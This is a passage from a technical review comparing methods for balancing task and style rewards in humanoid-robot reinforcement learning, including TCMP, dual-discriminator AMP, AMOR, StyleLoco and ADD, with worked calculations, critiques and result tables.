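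Under this formula, raising the style coefficient can even reduce style's contribution to the update. If the task and style gradients are perpendicular and both have length 1, each contributes 0.5. Doubling the style reward raises the task's weight to 0.8, so style contributes only $0.2 \times 2 = 0.4$. Normalising the advantages would remove this effect, but the paper does not mention doing so. The style coefficient of 0.5 may therefore still matter, although Zheng and colleagues present the method as free of manual tuning.

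A share near zero is also hard to reconcile with the results. The robot would have learned almost entirely from the style gradient, yet on natural walking TCMP followed commands better than the task-only policy. Either the style gradient happened to improve task performance throughout training, or the program used a different formula.

Zheng and colleagues compared the changing share with fixed ones. Low fixed shares reduced task performance, and high ones produced something close to a task-only policy. This is the usual trade-off, because a fixed share of the gradients is equivalent to a fixed weight on the rewards. The comparison suggests that a changing share can beat the fixed values they tried, but it does not show that the share responds to conflict.

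The program also departs from the theory by calculating the share only once per iteration. PPO normally takes several steps on each batch, and the gradients change after every step, so the guarantee holds for at most the first step. The Adam optimiser also rescales each parameter's update separately, which can turn the step away from the calculated direction. In practice, TCMP is a weighted sum whose weight changes between iterations.

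### Code and replication

The code for the experiments could show which formula produced the reported returns. Zheng and colleagues built the experiments partly on *beyondAMP*, Zheng's open-source package, which adds AMP to the IsaacLab simulator. A copy of its instructions from early January 2026, about three weeks before the paper, describes "Basic", "Soft" and "Hard" versions of AMP for the G1 but does not mention TCMP. In March, the GitHub page of Renforce Dynamics, the group Zheng leads, listed nine repositories as its best work, none of them for TCMP. The formula therefore remains unknown.

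No independent replication seems to have appeared by October 2026. The closest related work is *Learning Context-Aware Motion Priors for Humanoid Control* (2026), from another group, which also addresses irrelevant or conflicting recordings. Its method uses high-advantage actions to learn which recorded movements suit the current situation, and the paper reports better task performance on five humanoid tasks. This supports the view that unsuitable recordings are a real problem, but it does not test TCMP's update.

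A replication could start by measuring how often task and style gradients conflict on the G1, and whether the conflict increases as the recordings become less suitable. It could use the method from *Towards Adaptive Humanoid Control via Multi-Behavior Distillation and Reinforced Fine-Tuning* (2025), which averaged the cosine similarity between the gradients of two humanoid behaviours and found less conflict when training used PCGrad.

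## Systems that vary the balance or do without a fixed weight

ConsMimic and TCMP adjust the balance between task and style during training. At any given point in training, though, they apply the same balance whether the robot is walking or lying on the floor. Natural movement is very different in those two situations, and the best balance may differ too.

### One discriminator for walking and one for getting up

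To get up, a fallen robot has to roll over, bend its knees deeply and push against the floor with its hands. Recordings of walking contain none of this, so a discriminator trained on them would give almost no style reward to lying still or to most ways of getting up. It might even make recovery harder, because a robot lying with straight legs may look more like a walker than a robot on its hands and knees does. If the same discriminator were also trained on clips of people getting up, kneeling would earn style reward even when the command is to walk.

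The researchers behind *Unified Walking, Running, and Recovery for Humanoids via State-Dependent Adversarial Motion Priors*, from May 2026, therefore trained one Unitree G1 policy with two discriminators. The robot's tilt determines which one supplies the style reward. With $g_z$ for the vertical part of the gravity direction in the robot's own frame, which is −1 when the robot is upright, the program uses the recovery discriminator when

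$$|g_z + 1| > 0.6$$

and the locomotion discriminator otherwise.

The locomotion discriminator also receives the commanded forward speed, scaled to between 0 and 1. At a scaled speed of 0.3, for example, 30% of its recorded examples come from a running clip and 70% from a walking clip. Unlike in AMP, a relaxed walk therefore loses style reward when the command is to sprint. At medium speeds the examples mix walking and running, so it is unclear how well a jog would score.

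The style coefficient stays at 0.5 and only the reference motion changes. The effective weight can still change if one discriminator is stronger than the other. The style reward is $-\ln(1-p)$, where $p$ is the discriminator's estimate of the probability that the movement is recorded. Suppose $p$ is 0.9 when the robot is on the floor and 0.5 when it walks. The weighted style reward is then 1.15 per step on the floor and 0.35 per step walking. Unless the task reward is at least 0.80 per step higher for walking, the robot receives more total reward by staying on the floor. The task reward includes a posture term and a penalty for falling, which probably prevent this.

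The researchers describe the threshold as a tilt of about 37 degrees, but their formula gives about 66. They may have confused sine and cosine, since 37 degrees is the angle whose sine is 0.6. The difference matters because a robot getting up passes through a crouch, and with a 66-degree threshold the locomotion discriminator takes over earlier in that movement.

With one policy, the real G1 got up from its front and back, then walked and ran. It followed forward commands of up to 1 metre per second, or up to 3 in a fast mode that an operator switches on. The researchers report no success rates and no comparison with a single discriminator, so the demonstration shows the design can work but not that it needs two discriminators. The designer still sets the threshold, the style coefficient and the clips for each discriminator.

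*Learning Context-Aware Motion Priors for Humanoid Control* uses a learned adapter instead of such a threshold. The adapter adjusts the AMP discriminator to the situation, while the discriminator keeps training on AMP's usual objective.

*General Humanoid Whole-Body Control via Pretraining and Fast Adaptation* (2026) varies the reward weights, although its rewards track a recording and involve no discriminator. The program measures the horizontal distance between the recorded body's centre of mass and its centre of pressure, the point where the ground's force effectively acts. When this distance exceeds a hand-set threshold, the program reduces the tracking rewards, which leaves the robot freer to keep its balance. A similar rule could lower an AMP style weight, but it would have to use the robot's own balance because AMP does not match each moment to a recorded pose.

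### Running and jumping without AMP

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Gait Learning for Humanoid Robots Using Reinforcement Learning*, chose the balance for each gait before training. They trained five separate policies for the Lite 11, a robotic lower body with 12 joints. Their reward is

$$r = (1-\beta)\,\alpha\, r^S + \beta\, r^G$$

so the style coefficient is $\alpha(1-\beta)$.

| Gait | $\alpha$ | $\beta$ | Style coefficient | Estimated success rate |
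|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walking | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.06 | 95% |
| Stair climbing | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.06 | 85% |
| Goose-stepping | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.18 | 97% |
| Running | 0 | 1 | 0 | 96% |
| Jumping | 0 | 1 | 0 | 83% |

Walking's style coefficient is only 0.06, although its $\beta$ of 0.8 suggests a style share of 20%. Its task reward also includes a speed reward with a weight of 5. If the speed reward has a maximum of 1 and the program does not multiply it by the time step, it can contribute 67 times as much per step as style. Goose-stepping has three times walking's style coefficient because its distinctive straight-legged style matters more.

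A discriminator trained on walking can hinder learning to jump because it gives little reward for a deep squat, a fast takeoff or time in the air, while standing still would earn much of the style reward. With AMP's equal weights and 50 steps a second, a one-second attempt at a jump could lose about 19 points of weighted style reward compared with standing, if the style reward is 0.75 lower at each step ($50 \times 0.5 \times 0.75$). Early attempts also earn little for height and often end in a fall, so the policy could settle on standing, as in the three-behaviour example.

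This explanation is plausible, but the experiments do not test it. Wu and colleagues claim in their abstract that selective AMP outperforms uniform AMP on all five gaits. Their results compare goose-stepping trained with AMP to jumping trained without it, and include no gait trained both ways. For running, they argue only that a strong style reward "would likely" produce something closer to a fast walk. The claim about all five gaits is also hard to interpret, since three of them use AMP under either approach.

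The policies without AMP still had guidance on how to move, because the researchers in effect replaced the learned style reward with a hand-written one. The running reward encourages the hips and knees to follow a sine wave with a 0.4-second cycle, half as long as the walking cycle. The jumping reward uses a four-second template with phases for the squat, takeoff, flight, landing and standing.

AMP can also work for fast movement. The G1 with two discriminators ran at commanded speeds of up to 3 metres per second, and the original AMP characters ran and leapt when the recordings included those movements. The problem is therefore more likely to be missing or unsuitable recordings than speed itself, and Wu and colleagues note that recordings of running and jumping are limited. In their system, the designer decides by hand which gaits use AMP, and also sets $\alpha$, $\beta$ and the weights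 within the task reward.

### DAMP's missing schedule

Another option is to change the balance during training. *DAMP*, from October 2026, credits "dynamic reward interpolation" with balancing task and style on the 1.2-metre Noetix N2 humanoid, but its formula is the ordinary weighted sum. The paper gives no rule for changing the coefficients, no values for them and no comparison with fixed ones, so it is unclear what was dynamic or whether it helped.

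The paper's only experiment on the style reward removes AMP. During training, the program makes the terrain harder when a robot covers more than half the required distance and easier when it covers less. The average terrain level therefore measures how well a policy handles difficult terrain.

| Training | Stairs | Slopes | Rough ground |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full DAMP | 5.76 | 5.84 | 5.89 |
| Without AMP | 4.74 | 4.89 | 4.32 |
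| Without the denoising loss | 3.38 | 3.36 | 3.78 |

The denoising loss trains the network to reconstruct information that the robot's sensors do not measure directly, such as ground friction. It mattered more than AMP, but removing AMP still lowered the level by about 1 on stairs and slopes and by 1.6 on rough ground. These figures are averages over several runs, with no spread reported. Without AMP, the robot also lifted its legs too high, knocked its ankles and moved asymmetrically.

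These results contrast with the ConsMimic experiments, in which a fixed style share of 0.5 stopped a humanoid from climbing stairs. *DAMP* may have used a lower style weight or more suitable recordings, but we can't tell which without the coefficients. The designer still has to choose both coefficients and the weights of 14 task terms.

Work on robot hands has more explicit schedules. In *UniBYD* (2025), the weight on imitating a human demonstration falls as the robot's success rate improves, and the weight on the goal rises. By the end, imitation has almost no influence. The program in *EaDex* (2026) reduces its imitation rewards only when all of these conditions hold:

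- training has passed a minimum waiting time
- enough time has passed since the last reduction
- the reward for touching the object is above a threshold
- the average episode length is above a threshold

The designer thus has at least four settings to choose in place of one constant.

Such schedules suit cases where the demonstration is only a means of learning the task. If the humanoid must also look natural, reducing the style weight almost to zero removes the incentive to stay natural, and further training could move the policy towards an ugly but effective gait. ConsMimic uses the opposite order, training on the task alone before adding style.

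*Decoupling Task and Behavior* (2026) also starts with part of the reward and adds the rest later. It compares a sudden change of weights with linear and cosine transitions. The researchers expected that a sudden change could destabilise the policy, because the predicted returns shift, and that a very slow one would waste computation. *DAMP* lacks a comparison of this kind that includes the best constant weight.

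### AMOR: changing the weights after training

In *AMOR*, a project led by Disney Research and the Federal University of Rio Grande do Sul, Alegre, Serifi and colleagues (2025) trained a policy whose reward weights can be changed after training, so a poor first guess matters much less. The rewards come from motion tracking rather than a style discriminator. Six compare the character's joints, limbs, orientation and velocities with a recording, and a seventh rewards smooth movement. The character has no separate task, such as obeying a speed command.

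Training works as follows.

1. At the start of each episode, the program draws seven random weights that add up to 1.
2. The policy and the critic both receive these weights as inputs.
3. The critic predicts a separate return for each of the seven rewards, which gives seven advantages for every action.
4. The program multiplies the advantages by the episode's weights, adds them, normalises the result and updates the policy with an extended version of PPO.

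Alegre and colleagues train a policy under many different reward weights, so a user can change the weights after training and see the effect immediately. On a real two-legged robot, they raised the smoothness weight to reduce jitter in a dance. They also tuned a double pirouette, for which a single set of weights was not enough because it needed a high velocity weight at the start to build up spin and more smoothness towards the end.

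Tuning the pirouette took about a day, compared with about five days to train the policy. However, ordinary PPO with one fixed set of weights converged faster than this more flexible method, and the researchers acknowledge a performance gap between the two.

They then trained a second policy to choose the weights from moment to moment, using a reward from a discriminator that compares the character's movement with the recordings. On the simulated humanoid, the average joint error was 9.55 degrees with the policy's weights and 10.02 degrees with seven equal weights. Equal weights are an easy baseline to beat, so this result does not show that varying the weights works better than using well-tuned fixed ones.

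A separately trained discriminator also rated the movement as more realistic, with an average logit (the raw score before conversion to a probability) of −15.48 instead of −18.02. Even −15.48 corresponds to a probability of only about one in five million that the movement was recorded rather than simulated, so the discriminator could still easily distinguish the two.

### What would carry over from AMOR to AMP

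A humanoid policy could receive the task and style weights as inputs and use a critic with two outputs. A designer could then adjust the balance after training. There would still be switch points, so the character in the earlier three-behaviour example would still go from standing to walking as the task weight passed 0.28. But the designer could find that point in minutes instead of training a new policy for every weight.

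The style reward is harder to carry over because AMP's discriminator learns from the policy's own movement, so the reward for a movement depends on what the policy does under other weights. This does not happen with AMOR's tracking formulas. Suppose half of the policy's motion consists of lunges, produced under high task weights, and the other half matches the recordings perfectly. Natural movement is then half as common in the policy's motion as in the recordings, so an ideal discriminator gives it a score of 1/3. The lunges therefore raise the natural gait's style reward from the usual 0.75 to 0.89.

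Giving the discriminator the weights as an input could fix this, since it would then compare each movement with others made under the same weights. Mode collapse may be a bigger obstacle. When Alegre and colleagues used the discriminator's reward directly in the main policy, the policy collapsed, so they moved that reward to the second policy.

*One Policy, Many Styles* comes closer to an AMP version. Its G1 policy receives preference weights for five aspects of style, such as arm swing and foot clearance. For each 300-step episode, the program draws new weights from a distribution that favours one or two large ones, whereas AMOR makes every combination equally likely. A user can later ask for more arm swing, but the overall weights on the task and on the style preferences are fixed before training.

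AMOR's designer also chooses some things before training, including the seven rewards and a scale for each of their terms. After training, someone still has to choose the weights or design a reward for the policy that chooses them.

### StyleLoco's adjustable weights and limping gait

The discriminator weights in Ma, Meng and colleagues (2025), in *StyleLoco*, are adjustable in a more limited sense. The researchers set them before training, so each new balance requires a new policy. Their method starts with a teacher policy that learns locomotion from hand-written rewards and receives information that a real robot lacks. A student policy, which uses only the robot's own sensors, then learns from

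$$r = r^G + w_T\, r_T + w_M\, r_M$$

where $r_T$ comes from a discriminator trained on the teacher's movement and $r_M$ from one trained on human recordings. Both use AMP's style formula.

The second discriminator could help when the recordings do not suit the command. A gait unlike the recordings can still earn reward for resembling the teacher's, which is known to work. But the teacher's gait may be stiff, so increasing $w_T$ can make the student's gait less natural.

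The researchers compared four versions on a simulated Unitree H1. The third uses DAgger, a method in which the student copies the teacher's actions in situations the student itself encounters.

| Training | Speed reward | Turning reward | Survival (steps) | Energy use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recordings only | 4.229 | 2.249 | 813 | 0.065 |
| Recordings and teacher in one discriminator | 4.665 | 2.413 | 824 | 0.093 |
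| Copying the teacher, plus a style discriminator | 5.059 | 2.384 | 827 | 0.079 |
| StyleLoco, with two discriminators | 5.485 | 2.644 | 847 | 0.081 |

StyleLoco earned 30% more speed reward than the version that learned only from recordings, but it used 25% more energy. Combining the same two sources in one discriminator performed worse, which suggests that separate discriminators helped. The table has no measure of naturalness, and the researchers do not report the values of $w_T$ and $w_M$.

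In their limping test, the teacher walks normally but the recording shows a person with a limp, so one discriminator favours an even gait and the other an uneven one. The student learned to limp in simulation and on the real H1. The researchers support this with pictures but report no numbers for speed error or resemblance to the recording. They write that changing the discriminator weights shifts the balance between limping and following commands, but they show no results for different weights. They list the need to tune these weights by hand as a limitation.

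### A discriminator that combines the errors

Zhang, Bashkirov and colleagues (2025), in *Physics-Based Motion Imitation with Adversarial Differential Discriminators*, remove the weighted sum altogether. Their adversarial differential discriminator (ADD) receives a list of errors, $\Delta$, such as the differences between the character's joint positions and those in a recording. A perfect performance has no errors, so the discriminator trains on a single positive example, a list of zeros. The policy's actual errors are the negative examples. The reward is

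$$r = -\ln(1 - D(\Delta))$$

where $D$ is between 0 and 1. The slope of $D$ with respect to each error acts as a weight, and these slopes change as the discriminator learns. In a small curve-fitting test, the largest slopes moved to the parts of the curve that the network had not yet learned to fit. A gradient penalty keeps the discriminator from giving a high score only to exactly zero error, which would leave the policy with nothing to follow.

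$D$ can be nonlinear, so like the Tchebycheff function, it may select compromises that a weighted sum cannot. However, ADD is not guaranteed to learn a suitable function.

Most of the experiments test tracking alone. ADD tracked a double vault over obstacles far more accurately than DeepMimic, with a position error of 0.030 metres against 0.223, but was far less accurate on a run, at 0.165 metres against 0.013. Zhang and colleagues also tested one conflict between a task and imitation, in which the character had to follow a commanded direction and speed while tracking a recording. They did not test a conflict between a task and an AMP-style discriminator.

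| Method | Position error, run (m) | Position error, walk (m) | Velocity error, run (m/s) | Velocity error, walk (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMP | 0.188 | 0.117 | 0.810 | 0.374 |
| DeepMimic | 0.048 | 0.034 | 0.882 | 0.411 |
| ADD | 0.029 | 0.024 | 0.803 | 0.274 |

ADD had the lowest error in every column, although its lead over AMP on running speed is smaller than the spread between runs. AMP's position errors are less informative because it does not track the recording.

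The supplement shows that this balance was not fully automatic. Zhang and colleagues multiplied the two task errors, for forward and sideways speed, by 50 before giving them to the discriminator. AMP and DeepMimic used equal weights of 0.5. If $e$ is a task error and the discriminator receives $50e$, then

$$\frac{\partial D}{\partial e} = 50\,\frac{\partial D}{\partial (50e)}$$

The gradient penalty limits the slope on the right, so the multiplier allows a much steeper response to the original error and works much like a hand-set task weight. The comparison might have looked different if the researchers had also tuned the weights of AMP and DeepMimic.

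The multiplier probably compensates for having only a few task errors in a long list of tracking errors. The researchers give a similar explanation for ADD's poor tracking of forward runs. The root's position takes up only three entries in the list, and the gradient penalty keeps the discriminator from giving those entries much more influence than the rest.

The balance ADD learns may not be the one the designer wants. In a test without motion recordings, ADD combined 12 objectives, including three steering commands, on a simulated Unitree Go1, a four-legged robot. The robot lifted its feet higher and moved more smoothly than with hand-tuned rewards, but followed speed commands slightly less well. ADD can also get stuck in local optima. The humanoid learned to lie down and get up again instead of completing a roll.

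With ADD, the designer still chooses which errors to include, their target values, any multipliers and the strength of the gradient penalty. Using ADD with AMP would also require a way to express style as an error. A large set of recordings does not specify the correct pose at each moment, so there is no target from which to compute an error. The gap between AMP's style reward and its maximum could serve as the error, but ADD's discriminator would then be learning to combine errors that depend on AMP's discriminator, which is still changing.
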